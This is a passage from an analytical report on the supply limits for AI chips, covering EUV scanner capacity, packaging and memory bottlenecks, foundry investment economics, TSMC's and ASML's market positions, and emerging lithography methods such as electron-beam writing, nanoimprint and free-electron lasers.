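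The calculation assumes that ASML expands no faster than Patel expected, that nobody retires an old scanner, and that scanners don't get faster. It also assumes that every scanner works on AI chips, that a gigawatt of chips always takes 2 million passes, and that nothing else runs short first. Patel said that he was ignoring improvements in the machines and that phones and PCs would use some of the scanners' capacity.

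ASML's later plans can be used to test the first assumption. The table starts from 275 machines, the middle of Patel's range, and adds 65 in 2026, 85 in 2027 and 104 in 2028. Unless otherwise noted in the row, output stays at 104 a year after 2028.

| Assumption | EUV machines at the end of 2030 | Wafers per hour | Gigawatts of AI chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's calculation | 700 | 75 | 200 |
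| ASML's plans up to 2028 | 740 | 75 | 210 |
| Output grows 30% every year to 2030 | 860 | 75 | 245 |
| ASML's plans, faster scanners | 740 | 100 | 280 |
| ASML's plans, half of the scanners make other products | 740 | 75 | 105 |

If ASML carries out the increase it is studying, it will reach Patel's 2030 output two years early. This raises the ceiling by only 5%, because a few dozen more machines add little to the total accumulated over many years. Even growth of 30% every year raises the ceiling by less than a quarter. Some of the 860 machines in that row would also not contribute in 2030, because technicians would still be assembling and testing the last ones shipped.

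Scanner speed matters more. The figure of 75 wafers an hour is cautious, since a scanner has averaged 125 over a full day. ASML also plans to make new machines about 50% faster by 2030, according to Fintool, a financial research site. If every scanner became 50% faster, the ceiling in the second row would rise from 210 to about 315 gigawatts. But most scanners in use in 2030 will be older ones that owners can only partly upgrade, and finer features need higher doses, which slow exposure.

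A gigawatt is also an unreliable unit here because it measures electricity, not computing. OpenAI's Jalapeño draws less power per die than Rubin, so a gigawatt of Jalapeño chips would need roughly 30 to 60% more dies and more EUV passes to make them. It would also do at least as much computing as a gigawatt of Rubin chips. Newer processes may need more EUV layers per wafer, while High-NA scanners can replace several passes with one. The 200-gigawatt figure is therefore uncertain, and the amount of computing it represents could change by more than the number of machines does.

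Chipmakers could also avoid the shortage by returning to 7 nm processes that don't use EUV. Patel thinks this could happen if demand became extreme, but considers it unlikely. Large AI models run on hundreds of chips at once, and with less computing on each chip, more data has to move between chips, which takes time and power.

The calculation does show that EUV wasn't the tightest limit in 2026. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, 275 machines could make chips for nearly 80 gigawatts a year if they did nothing else. Patel expected EUV to become the main constraint only in 2028 or 2029.

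### Packaging, memory and reallocation

The scarcest of three inputs, logic dies, HBM and advanced packaging, sets the output:

AI processors = the smallest of the numbers that logic, memory and packaging each allow.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), by value, in 2025. They also used over 90% of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging method for AI chips, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies, which are made on 3 to 5 nm processes. By these estimates, there was enough packaging and memory for at most about 10% more AI chips, but enough advanced logic for about eight times as many.

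Epoch AI estimated these shares indirectly, from companies' revenues, estimated prices and chip sizes. It allowed for logic dies being made about 16 weeks before the finished product ships, and packaged about 8 weeks before. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, the remaining share isn't necessarily spare, because some of it went to designers outside the four and some Chinese companies stockpiled memory before American export controls took effect. But the difference between 12% and 90% is too large for such errors to reverse the conclusion.

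Packaging capacity then grew quickly. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, CoWoS plants could process about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025. Capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, about the time TSMC now takes to build one fab. The Star's *TSMC says global chip market to hit $1.5 trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that TSMC forecasts average growth of more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. Packaging is simpler than making the chips, as Patel points out, so packaging shortages tend to be shorter. Memory capacity takes longer to add because memory fabs need their own EUV scanners and cleanrooms.

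The 12% figure also shows that production of AI chips could multiply before any new logic fab opened, because most leading-edge wafers in 2025 became processors for phones, PCs and other products. A foundry that switches a line from phone chips to AI chips on the same process needs no new building and few if any new machines. The first extra dies can come out after one production cycle of about four months, whereas a new fab takes two to three years.

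TSMC is similarly converting some 5 nm capacity to 3 nm and rearranging capacity across its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines to get more 3 nm output before new fabs open in 2027 and 2028, Evertiq reports. This takes longer than a change of product because engineers have to replace or adjust some of the machines and requalify the line, but the building, the utilities and most of the equipment are already there.

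Patel argues that this source of growth has almost run out, since Nvidia is already TSMC's largest customer and little capacity is left to take from phones and PCs. That seems too pessimistic given Epoch AI's figures for 2025, but AI's share of wafers has probably risen a lot since then. Epoch AI puts the 2025 supply of advanced logic wafers at 3.2 to 3.5 million. If the 20 gigawatts Patel expected for 2026 consisted entirely of Rubin systems, at 61,000 wafers per gigawatt, they would need about 1.2 million wafers, more than a third of that supply. Some of the remaining wafers go into networking chips and ordinary processors that AI data centres also need.

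The rest of the advanced wafers could technically be used for AI chips, but phone makers have contracts for them and will bid to keep them. They can also ask for more. MediaTek, which designs both phone chips and AI processors, has asked TSMC for extra capacity for every year from 2027 to 2029. Raising AI's share of advanced wafers from 12% to 36% triples the number of AI chips, but taking all the remaining wafers would not quite triple it again. Any further growth would require new fabs and scanners.

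## Why firms choose the pace they do

Someone has to decide to pay for new fabs and scanners years before they are ready. A chipmaker may know how to deliver chips sooner but have good financial reasons not to.

### The price of idle machines

Suppose a leading-edge fab costs $20 billion and its owner writes that off over five years. The fab then costs $4 billion a year, or about $11 million a day, whether or not it makes anything. If it can process at most 600,000 wafers a year,

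capital cost per wafer = $4 billion / (600,000 × utilisation).

That gives about $7,000 per wafer at 95% utilisation and $8,300 at 80%. These inputs are only illustrative, and both figures would halve if the fab ran for ten years. On these numbers, the extra slack at 80% costs about $1,300 per wafer, which is worthwhile if the chips on the wafer gain more than that in value by arriving earlier.

If the shorter queues save 30 days, the gain has to exceed $44 a day. A wafer of phone chips that sells for $20,000 and loses a fifth of its value in a year loses only $11 a day, so the slack isn't worth it. The gain is much larger for AI chips. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of AI computing, which needs 55,000 of the most advanced wafers, rents for about $10 billion a year. That is about $500 per wafer per day, which would cover the cost of the slack in three days. The rent also has to pay for memory,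 buildings and electricity, but a data centre can't earn any of it until the processors arrive.

Foundries run their fabs nearly full, partly because the extra profit from getting chips sooner goes to the owner of the data centre. A foundry gains from speed only if it can charge extra for it, as TSMC does for a few priority lots.

Slack also costs output. Take two identical fabs that start making a new chip on the same day, one at 80% utilisation and one at 95%. The first delivers 30 days sooner but finishes 90,000 fewer wafers a year. If t is the number of days since the busier fab's first delivery, the two have delivered equal numbers when

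480,000 × (t + 30) = 570,000 × t,

which gives t = 160. From then on the busier fab is ahead, and its lead keeps growing. A customer who will take every chip it can get for the next year is better off with the full fab. The owner could buy enough extra machines to have both speed and output, for about $3.75 billion in this example, but in a shortage customers would want those machines filled too.

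Slack therefore makes most sense when supply roughly meets demand and the chips lose value quickly, or for a small share of wafers such as first samples and respins. It is hardest to justify in a shortage, when customers are most impatient.

### Why waiting has value

New capacity takes years to produce chips for sale, and demand may have fallen by then. If it has, the owner can't recover the money, because a half-empty fab is worth little to anyone else. Economists treat a decision that can be postponed but not reversed as a real option, and they value it by comparing investing now with waiting for more information.

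Suppose a $20 billion fab will bring in $34 billion over its life if demand stays strong and $10 billion if it weakens, with equal odds. The owner can build now, or wait a year to see which happens and lose $5 billion of early sales if demand stays strong.

| Choice | Gain if demand is strong | Gain if demand is weak | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | $14 billion | −$10 billion | $2 billion |
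| Wait a year | $9 billion | 0 (no fab) | $4.5 billion |

Waiting is worth $4.1 billion after a 10% discount for the delay. Building now is profitable on average, but waiting is worth twice as much because the owner avoids the bad case. The owner should build now only if a year of early sales is worth more than about $9.6 billion.

박 (2026), in *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법*, describes a memory-chip cycle in which demand rises, all the makers race to expand, and two or three years later a glut of chips makes prices collapse. This happened after the boom of 2018 and again in 2023, after the pandemic. The time it takes to build a fab contributes to the glut, because every maker responds to the same high prices by ordering new capacity before its rivals' fabs have opened.

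Fixed costs make the glut worse. If a wafer costs $10,000 to make and $7,000 of that pays for the fab, the maker loses less by selling it for $4,000 than by stopping production. Prices can therefore fall far below full cost before makers cut output. Micron, the largest American memory maker, lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 financial year.

### Prepayments, long contracts and subsidies

In 2026 the makers had too little capacity, and they used the shortage to pass some of this risk to their customers. Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, reports that AI companies and cloud providers were signing three- to five-year agreements as prices surged. By July Samsung had signed five-year contracts with five large data-centre customers and was close to signing five more, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage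 stretches to 2028*. Such contracts will cover 60 to 70% of the company's future capacity and include upfront payments, according to TechSpot's *Samsung is locking in five-year chip deals* (2026).

Memory makers' earlier long-term agreements did little to protect them. A second article by 박, *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀* (2026), reports that Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said the old agreements lasted 12 months and were really handshakes. Most of Micron's new contracts run to the end of 2030. Customers have to pay for the agreed quantity even if they don't take it, and they have no contractual way out. Prices can still move, in most cases between a floor and a ceiling. Customers therefore take on much of the risk of a glut, and Micron gives up part of the profit it would make if the shortage got worse.

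The contracts protect suppliers only if customers can pay. Fourteen of Micron's first 16 contracts are worth a combined $100 billion or more, but prepayments and other financial commitments come to $22 billion, of which $18 billion is cash. The rest depends on customers still being able to pay in 2029 or 2030. *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand* (Hsiao, 2026) describes talk in the industry of suppliers helping to finance their AI customers, which would return the risk to the suppliers.

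In the fab example, if customers promise to pay $5 billion should demand turn out weak, the average gain from building now rises from $2 billion to $4.5 billion, which beats waiting. The promise costs the customers $2.5 billion on average. A government grant of $2.5 billion would have the same effect, but only if the owner would lose it by waiting. If the grant were still available next year, waiting would be worth $5.2 billion, so the owner would still wait. A subsidy meant to speed up construction therefore needs a deadline. When the US Congress raised its tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35% in 2025, it kept the condition that construction must begin by the end of 2026.

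Subsidies don't bring in customers. *Semiconductor design and manufacturing*, a McKinsey analysis (Bauer, Burkacky and colleagues, 2020), modelled a fab making 5 nm chips. The fab broke even in about five years at high utilisation with little or no government support, but needed almost ten years at 55% utilisation, even with a large subsidy.

### TSMC's spending in 2026

TSMC spent $40.9 billion on factories and equipment in 2025. In January 2026 it budgeted $52–56 billion for the year, and its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts he was "very nervous" about it. According to the transcript, *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei had spent months asking cloud companies for evidence that AI was making them money, and had checked that they could afford what they requested. The company also said it would keep utilisation healthy "through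 the cycle", meaning in bad years as well as good ones.

In July TSMC raised the budget to $60–64 billion. Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that he didn't simply add up what customers said they needed, because "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." If three chip designers each honestly expect to win half of a market, their orders add up to one and a half times the market. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand, and it tracks data centre construction to make sure its chips won't end up in storage.

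TSMC's capital budget has grown roughly in step with its sales. In January it was 34% of the revenue the company then expected for the year. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that by October TSMC had raised its forecast for sales growth from almost 30% to 44% but kept the budget it set in July. That budget was 35% of the revenue it then expected. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026) puts the share at around 30% over the previous three years, so TSMC isn't committing a much larger part of its revenue than before. Some of the July increase also went on higher prices for the same machines.

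TSMC has committed to spending more in later years. Its board approved $146.6 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC’s 2026 Capital Approvals Reach About $146.6 Billion* (2026), more than twice what the company planned to spend that year. On average, analysts surveyed by Bloomberg expected it to spend $75 billion in 2027, and UBS expected $90 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026).

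TSMC can also put up buildings first and decide later how fast to equip them. In July it promised another $100 billion for Arizona but gave no timetable, and Wei said progress would depend on the market (Deng 2026, *TSMC pledges extra US$100b for Arizona fab expansion*).

TSMC may be expanding too cautiously. Wei called the gap between supply and demand "very big" in July, though in October he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow (Yicai's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, 2026). In hindsight, TSMC should have ordered more in 2024. But the company that pays for a fab doesn't gain the most from it. TSMC invested $101 billion in the three years to 2025, while Nvidia sold more than that in a single quarter of 2026. TSMC would lose far more than Nvidia if a new fab sat empty, but less than Nvidia if a needed fab were never built.

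Customers can correct this by committing early. Patel says Nvidia secured most of TSMC's 3 nm capacity partly because it signed non-cancellable orders, and may have paid deposits, well before Google and Amazon did. When Google asked for much more capacity in late 2025, TSMC could offer perhaps 5 to 10% extra for 2026.

### What sets the interval between generations

A chip designer faces a similar choice about when to replace its products. Frequent releases keep the product close to the best that engineers can make, but sales of each new generation have to cover the cost of developing it.

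Suppose a generation costs F to develop. Suppose also that every year by which the chip on sale lags behind the best possible chip reduces yearly profit by a. If releases are T years apart, the chip on sale is T/2 years behind on average, so

total cost per year = F/T + aT/2.

This is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

T = √(2F/a).

With F at $5 billion and a at $2.5 billion, the best interval is two years. If the market becomes four times as large, a rises to $10 billion and the best interval falls to one year. A larger market therefore justifies more frequent releases.

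Estimates of F vary widely. Bauer and colleagues estimate that designing a chip costs about $300 million at 7 nm and $540 million at 5 nm. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* (2022) rejects such figures and says that start-ups SemiAnalysis worked with had made 7 nm chips for $50–75 million, including software. It estimates that a set of masks costs more than $10 million at 7 nm and around $40 million at 3 nm.

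Even the low estimates are large for a start-up. If it spends $75 million on design and $40 million on masks, and earns $50 million a year before those costs, it needs more than two years of sales to recover them. Nvidia sold $20 billion of Rubin systems in one quarter, which is $540 million every two and a half days. Each system contains several newly designed chips, but their design and mask costs are small compared with those sales.

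Nvidia's history suggests that something else now sets its pace. Its data-centre business sold $15 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023, and it now sells more than 25 times as much. If a grew in proportion, the formula would shorten a two-year interval to less than five months, or to about eight months if F also tripled. Nvidia now releases chips every year, but its main new families still arrive about two years apart (Hopper in 2022, Blackwell in 2024 and Rubin in 2026), with upgraded versions such as Blackwell Ultra in between.

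A firm may delay a new chip because it would take sales from the old one. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does. If the old chip earns $10 billion a year and the new one would earn $14 billion, the monopolist gains $4 billion a year by releasing it, while a newcomer would gain the full $14 billion. This reason to wait disappears once a rival is about to release a better chip, because the old chip will lose its sales anyway. Nvidia now competes with AMD and with chips designed by its own largest customers.

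The shortage weakens this reason further, because while it lasts, a new generation doesn't make the old one hard to sell. Patel calculates that if buyers could get as many new chips as they liked, the rent for an H100, a Hopper processor, would fall from $2 an hour in 2024 to about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. Instead, some AI companies have signed two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour, because they can't get enough of the newer chips and can earn more with each old one as AI models improve.

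Customers also need time to install new systems. A Hopper rack typically drew around 40 kW and could be cooled with air, while a Blackwell rack with 72 processors draws about 120 kW and needs liquid cooling, so data centres designed for Hopper couldn't take Blackwell racks without modification. Engineers also have to adapt and test their software. If Nvidia released a new system every six months, many buyers would still be installing one when the next came out. Together with the design and manufacturing delays, this probably explains Nvidia's interval between generations better than the need to recover costs does.

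### Rising costs and learning curves

Fab costs, like development costs, rise with each generation. Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, is the observation that the price of a new fab doubles about every four years. The figures from Bauer and colleagues fit it well. The price of a standard unit of fab capacity rose from $0.4 billion for 65 nm chips to $5.4 billion for 5 nm, a factor of 13.5 over roughly 15 years, or one doubling about every four years. The last step alone, from 7 nm to 5 nm, nearly doubled the price.

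Fabs have become more expensive partly because they are larger and make more chips. But TSMC says that the same wafer capacity costs substantially more at 2 nm than at 3 nm, and will cost still more for A14, the process it plans to introduce in 2028. In the early 2000s, more than twenty companies made leading-edge logic chips. Today only TSMC, Samsung and Intel do, because few others sell enough to justify the expense.

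Research has become more expensive too. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They added up research spending by chipmakers and their equipment suppliers and divided it by the wages of skilled workers, which gives an effective number of researchers. They then used the relationship

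growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

The number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or almost 7% a year. At that rate, the industry has to double its research effort every ten years to keep the same pace.

One objection is that Bloom and co-authors count the extra researchers' salaries but only some of their results, since those researchers not only increased density but also made chips faster, more reliable and easier to design. Another is that output per researcher rose if one counts transistors instead of percentages, because a 35% increase in 2014 added far more transistors per chip than a 35% increase in 1971. The average researcher may also have become less exceptional as the field grew, which would lower output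 per researcher even if the problems had not become harder.

Teresa Fort and colleagues offer a broader reply in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025). They followed American firms over 46 years and found that patents per researcher rose, and that patents remained about as closely linked to firms' growth. This weakens the claim that ideas are getting harder to find across the whole economy, but it is little evidence about transistors, since a patent can cover a tiny improvement. Even if these replies are right, the industry had to spend much more to keep density growing at the same rate.

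Learning curves work in the opposite direction. As a factory makes more of a product, its engineers find faults and waste, and each chip becomes cheaper. If x is the total number made so far, a typical curve is

cost = (cost of the first unit) × x^(−b).

Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow, in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), studied seven generations of memory chips made between 1974 and 1992. On average, costs fell by 20% each time total output doubled (b = 0.32). At that rate, ten doublings cut costs by almost 90%. Growing demand makes the current generation's costs fall sooner, which helps firms pay for the next one.

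Irwin and Klenow found, however, that experience with making one generation of chips helped little with the next. TSMC seems to do better today, judging by how few defects its 2 nm process had before mass production, but a new process still starts out less profitable. TSMC began making 3 nm chips in volume at the end of 2022 and expected their profit margin to reach the company average only in 2026. Its 2 nm process was reducing the overall margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of that year. A foundry that introduced new processes twice as often would have more of its output in this less profitable early phase.

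Bloom and co-authors measured the research effort needed to reach the next generation of chips, while learning curves describe how costs fall within a generation, so both findings can be true. Rising costs slow progress only if sales don't keep up. In 2026, AI sales were growing much faster than the cost of a fab.

### One foundry and one scanner maker

TechSoda estimates that TSMC makes more than 90% of the advanced logic chips in AI servers. ASML is the only company that sells EUV scanners. Whether this concentration of suppliers slows progress depends partly on whether progress means better chips or more of them.

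A single large producer has advantages in making better chips. It can spread research and fab costs over more wafers, and one customer's extra orders can make up for another's cancellation. It also learns faster. Irwin and Klenow found that a firm learns three times as much from its own output as from the same amount of output at another firm. If two equal firms split a market, each benefits from only two-thirds of the total experience (half from its own output and a third of the other half). With costs falling 20% per doubling of experience, their chips would cost about 14% more to make than a single firm's.

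Evidence on whether rivalry speeds up chip development is mixed. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011), Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon modeled the PC processor market and estimated that Intel's products would have improved 4.2% faster without AMD. Processors last for years, so a monopolist has to persuade people to replace chips they already own, and without AMD, Intel would have kept more of the profit from those upgrades. Higher prices would still have left buyers $12 billion a year worse off. But Intel's progress slowed badly when AMD was weak for several years after 2011. This doesn't prove that the lack of competition was to blame, because Intel also had serious technical trouble with its 10 nm process.

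A dominant firm's caution can also hold back other firms. TSMC plans to start using High-NA scanners in 2030, when it expects them to be mature and cheap enough for mass production. If it has misjudged the timing, most designers of advanced chips will have to wait as well.

Concentration looks more harmful to the number of chips produced. TSMC had a gross margin of almost 68% in the second quarter of 2026 and still couldn't meet demand. If there had been several strong foundries, one might have expanded early to win customers from the others. Memory makers produced their gluts this way, which hurt the makers but gave buyers plenty of cheap chips. Competition doesn't guarantee supply, though. Three large companies dominate memory, and in 2026 memory was scarce too, with gross margins as high as 86% according to Wei.

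TSMC and ASML have also charged less than they could. Wei said TSMC would not suddenly raise its prices four- or fivefold because its customers couldn't survive that. Patel says ASML has never raised the price of its scanners by more than their performance improved. Low prices leave customers more money for new designs, but they also give suppliers less reason and less money to expand, which prolongs the shortage.

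Concentration has probably helped TSMC and ASML develop new technology but slowed the growth of capacity during the AI boom. TSMC itself showed signs of the second effect in July, when Wei welcomed a rival packaging method from Intel because TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth. A second source of leading-edge wafers would help even more, but Wei estimates that choosing a process, designing for it and bringing it to high volume takes about five years. A customer who turned to another foundry when the shortage became obvious in 2026 would not get large quantities until around 2031.

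## Printing chips without masks or with new light sources

Only ASML sells the scanners that print leading-edge chips, and a scanner can't print a new design until the fab has a set of masks for it. Several companies are trying to do without the masks, the scanners, or the scanners' light source. Mask-free writing could produce the first samples of a chip sooner. The other methods would mostly let fabs print more wafers or print them at lower cost.

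### Writing with electron beams

An electron-beam writer draws a pattern by steering a narrow beam of electrons across a resist-coated wafer and switching it on and off. The machine reads the pattern from a file, so it needs no mask. Writing can start as soon as a technician loads the layout, according to *Accelerating Innovation With An E-Beam Lithography System*, a vendor-written article in Semiconductor Engineering.

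Engineers have used electron beams for lithography since the 1970s, and the limitation has always been throughput rather than resolution, according to de Boer (2023) in *Multi e-beam direct write*. LaPedus's *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool* reports a resolution below 5 nm for one commercial single-beam machine. Dense patterns are harder because electrons scatter in the resist and bounce back from the wafer, exposing neighbouring lines. Zyvex Labs, which is developing a rival method, puts the practical limit at 10 nm lines with 10 nm gaps in *Atomically-Precise Nano-Imprint Lithography*. That is still finer than the 13 nm lines and gaps that a standard EUV scanner can print in a single exposure, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-based firm delivers its first chipmaking tool*.

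Speed falls steeply as the lines get finer. In the mid-1990s Donald Tennant compared the lithography tools of the time and found a pattern now known as Tennant's law, which he published in a 1999 book chapter, *Limits of Conventional Lithography*:

area written per second = k × R⁵.

R is the resolution, and k measures how good the technology is. Semiconductor Engineering's *Tennant's Law Part 2* gives k as about 4.3 nm⁻³ s⁻¹ in 1995. Two of the five powers of R come from geometry, since halving a pixel's width quadruples the number of pixels. The other three come from the extra time each smaller pixel takes to write, partly because a beam focused to a smaller spot has to carry less current. Halving the feature size therefore makes writing 2⁵ = 32 times slower.

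At 10 nm, a 1995 machine would have written 4.3 × 10⁵ nm² per second. A 300 mm wafer has an area of 7.07 × 10¹⁶ nm², so one layer would have taken

(7.07 × 10¹⁶) / (4.3 × 10⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 5,200 years.

| Feature width | Time to write one layer of one wafer, 1995 technology |
|---|---|
| 100 nm | 19 days |
| 20 nm | 160 years |
| 10 nm | 5,200 years |

An EUV scanner prints 13 nm features across a wafer in about 16 seconds, nearly three billion times as fast as the formula gives for that width. It is this fast because a mask lets it print an enormous number of pixels at once.

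Tennant's law describes a technical limit, since k rises as machines improve. In optical lithography, k rose fast enough for each new generation of scanners to print both finer features and more area per hour. Semiconductor Engineering predicted that this would be harder with EUV, because smaller features need a higher dose to limit shot noise, and that source power would have to double at every node just to keep throughput constant. ASML's source power doubled twice, from 250 W in 2018 to 1,000 W in a 2025 demonstration.

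### Many beams at once

Adding beams to an electron-beam mask writer makes it faster, but by far less than the number of beams would suggest. A machine from the Austrian company IMS Nanofabrication has 262,144 beams and can write an optical mask in 10 hours, compared with 30 for an older type of machine, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Zyvex Labs puts the speedup at ten times, citing a conversation with a mask maker. The gain is limited partly because electrons repel each other, so sending more current through one set of lenses blurs the image. The older machines also printed whole rectangles at a time, which already made them much faster than a single point-like beam.

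Taking ten hours to write a mask is acceptable because the fab will use it on thousands of wafers. A machine that writes directly on wafers has to repeat the work for each wafer. A wafer holds about 700 trillion 10 nm pixels, so writing 100 wafers an hour would mean sending 20 trillion on-off instructions a second, each to the right beam at the right moment.

The Dutch company Mapper spent almost two decades trying to build such a machine. Its last model had about 65,000 beams and was designed to print one wafer an hour with fairly coarse patterns. Mapper planned to reach ten wafers an hour by using ten times as many beams, and then to cluster ten machines to match the output of one optical scanner. It went bankrupt in December 2018, and ASML bought its patents. KLA, a large American equipment maker, had already given up a similar project.

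Both had technical difficulties, but timing probably hurt them as much. Chipmakers wouldn't redesign their production around a machine that hadn't reached full speed, and Mapper needed their money to reach it. By 2018 EUV was entering production and took the only market large enough to pay for the remaining development. De Boer sees the remaining market for multi-beam writers in low-volume wafers, for which EUV is too expensive.

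The American company Multibeam is selling a new electron-beam system, the MBX, for packaging, optical chips and quantum computing, which it says don't need EUV. Each beam has its own miniature column to keep it apart from the others, and one machine can have about 18 columns. LaPedus reports a resolution of 30 nm and below and ten times the productivity of single-beam tools. A Taiwanese university has ordered one for delivery in 2027.

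Much faster machines exist only as plans. TechRadar's *Russia's new lithograph could arrive already behind the rest of the world* reports a Russian start-up's claim that it could cut exposure from two weeks per wafer to five minutes, which would still be almost 20 times as long as an EUV scanner takes. The start-up has built and tested an electron source with many cathodes, and a complete prototype is due in three years. 3DTested's *Norwegian start-up raises 40 million for helium atom beam lithography* (2026) reports that the start-up Lace has raised $40 million. Lace uses helium atoms instead of electrons because the atoms carry no charge and so don't repel each other.

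### Stamping the pattern

Nanoimprint lithography presses a quartz template into liquid resist, hardens the resist with ultraviolet light, and lifts the template away. It needs neither an EUV source nor the mirrors that limit ASML's output. According to LaPedus, Canon's machines have a resolution of 15 nm or finer. Canon has reported 80 to 100 wafers an hour from a cluster of four imprint stations, less than half the speed of a current EUV scanner.

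Most of the method's problems arise because the template touches the wafer. A hard particle caught between them can scratch the template, which then stamps the same flaw into every later chip. Silicon Almanac's *Writing with light* gives a figure of about 91 exposure fields per wafer, each of which needs its own impression. To illustrate how clean the process has to be, suppose a damaging particle turned up once in 10,000 impressions. A template would then last about 110 wafers on average, and a fab that starts 50,000 wafers a month would go through about 450 templates a month for a single layer. An optical mask never touches the wafer, and a thin film keeps dust far enough from the mask's pattern that the dust prints out of focus.

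Templates are also harder to make than masks. A scanner shrinks the mask pattern by a factor of four, and any flaw in the mask shrinks with it. A template's features are the same size as the printed ones, so a 10 nm line needs a 10 nm groove, which is about the limit for dense electron-beam writing. Fabs can reduce wear on the expensive original by stamping copies from it and printing wafers with the copies. Zyvex Labs proposes making finer templates with a scanning probe that patterns individual atoms.

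Alignment is the main drawback today, according to LaPedus. Each layer has to line up with the one below to within a nanometre or two, but a stiff template doesn't perfectly match a slightly curved wafer. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese company Prinano has built a mechanism that adjusts the template's shape to the wafer.

Canon shipped a nanoimprint machine to the Texas Institute for Electronics in September 2024. Prinano said in June 2026 that it could mass-produce optical chips by nanoimprint. *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV* (Liu, 2026) reports debate over volumes, yields and whether the method suits other chips. Memory is a more promising large market than logic, because memory chips have spare cells that can replace faulty ones. Nanoimprint doesn't bring the first samples of a chip any sooner, since every layer still needs a template.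 If the defects were solved, it could shorten the time to build capacity, because the machines are simpler than EUV scanners.

### Light from particle accelerators

ASML makes EUV light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. The American company xLight wants to make it with a free-electron laser, which sends electrons at almost the speed of light through a long row of magnets. The magnets swing the electrons from side to side, which makes them give off light. This light pushes the electrons into thin slices one wavelength apart. The electrons in each slice then radiate in step, so the power rises with the square of their number.

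*Accelerator-based lithography and the Induction Storage Ring Light Source* (Ehrlichman, 2026) surveys such projects and lists figures supplied by the companies. One xLight accelerator would send 2 kW of light to each of 16 scanners and use 8 MW of electricity. A plasma source uses 1 MW to deliver 500 W to one scanner, so the xLight accelerator would need an eighth as much electricity for the same amount of light. KEK, a Japanese physics laboratory, estimates that a 10 kW accelerator source would cost $400 million to build and $40 million a year to run. It estimates that a 1 kW plasma source costs $80 million to build and $60 million a year to run, so ten of them would cost twice as much to build as the accelerator and 15 times as much to run.

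No accelerator has yet achieved these figures in a fab. Ehrlichman describes an ordinary free-electron laser as about 80 m long, with less than 400 W of output and a price above $500 million. xLight expects to do better by recovering energy from the used electrons. The laser's light must also be very steady. A plasma source keeps dose errors well below 1%, while free-electron lasers can be unstable. If one accelerator feeds 16 scanners, a fault stops all of them, so xLight plans to install two accelerators.

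In June 2026 the US government finalised a $150 million award for xLight's first free-electron laser system, in Albany, New York (xLight, 2026). The company was also raising $350 million (Dina, 2026, *xLight EUV bet*) and aims to demonstrate the system in 2028. *Free-Electron Lasers for Large-Scale EUV Lithography* (Nguyen, 2026), presented at a conference in May, described the company's design using simulations and conceptual analyses. Elon Musk, who plans a large chip factory called Terafab, endorsed free-electron lasers in August in a two-word reply on X (TrendForce, 2026, *Musk Signals Interest in FEL-EUV for Terafab*). A month later ASML was staying with 1,000 W plasma sources (Shilov, 2026, *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech*).

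ASML's preference matters because xLight makes only the light and needs ASML's scanners to use it. A brighter source would let a fab raise the dose or print more wafers on each scanner, which would add capacity without more scanners. But it wouldn't help ASML get mirrors faster. Patel, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool*, also expect wafer-stage speed and mirror heating to limit the gain.

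Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, wants to replace the whole scanner with one that uses X-rays, and to run the machines in its own fabs. X-rays have shorter wavelengths than EUV light and can in principle print finer lines. Working through American national laboratories, Substrate has printed lines 12 nm wide and round holes of the same width. The lines were 36 nm apart, centre to centre. Patel and colleagues give a spacing of 23 nm for TSMC's finest wires and a target of 20 to 22 nm for processes named 2 nm to 1 nm. The 30 nm spacing of the holes was more impressive. It isn't clear whether the images show resist or a pattern already etched into the wafer.

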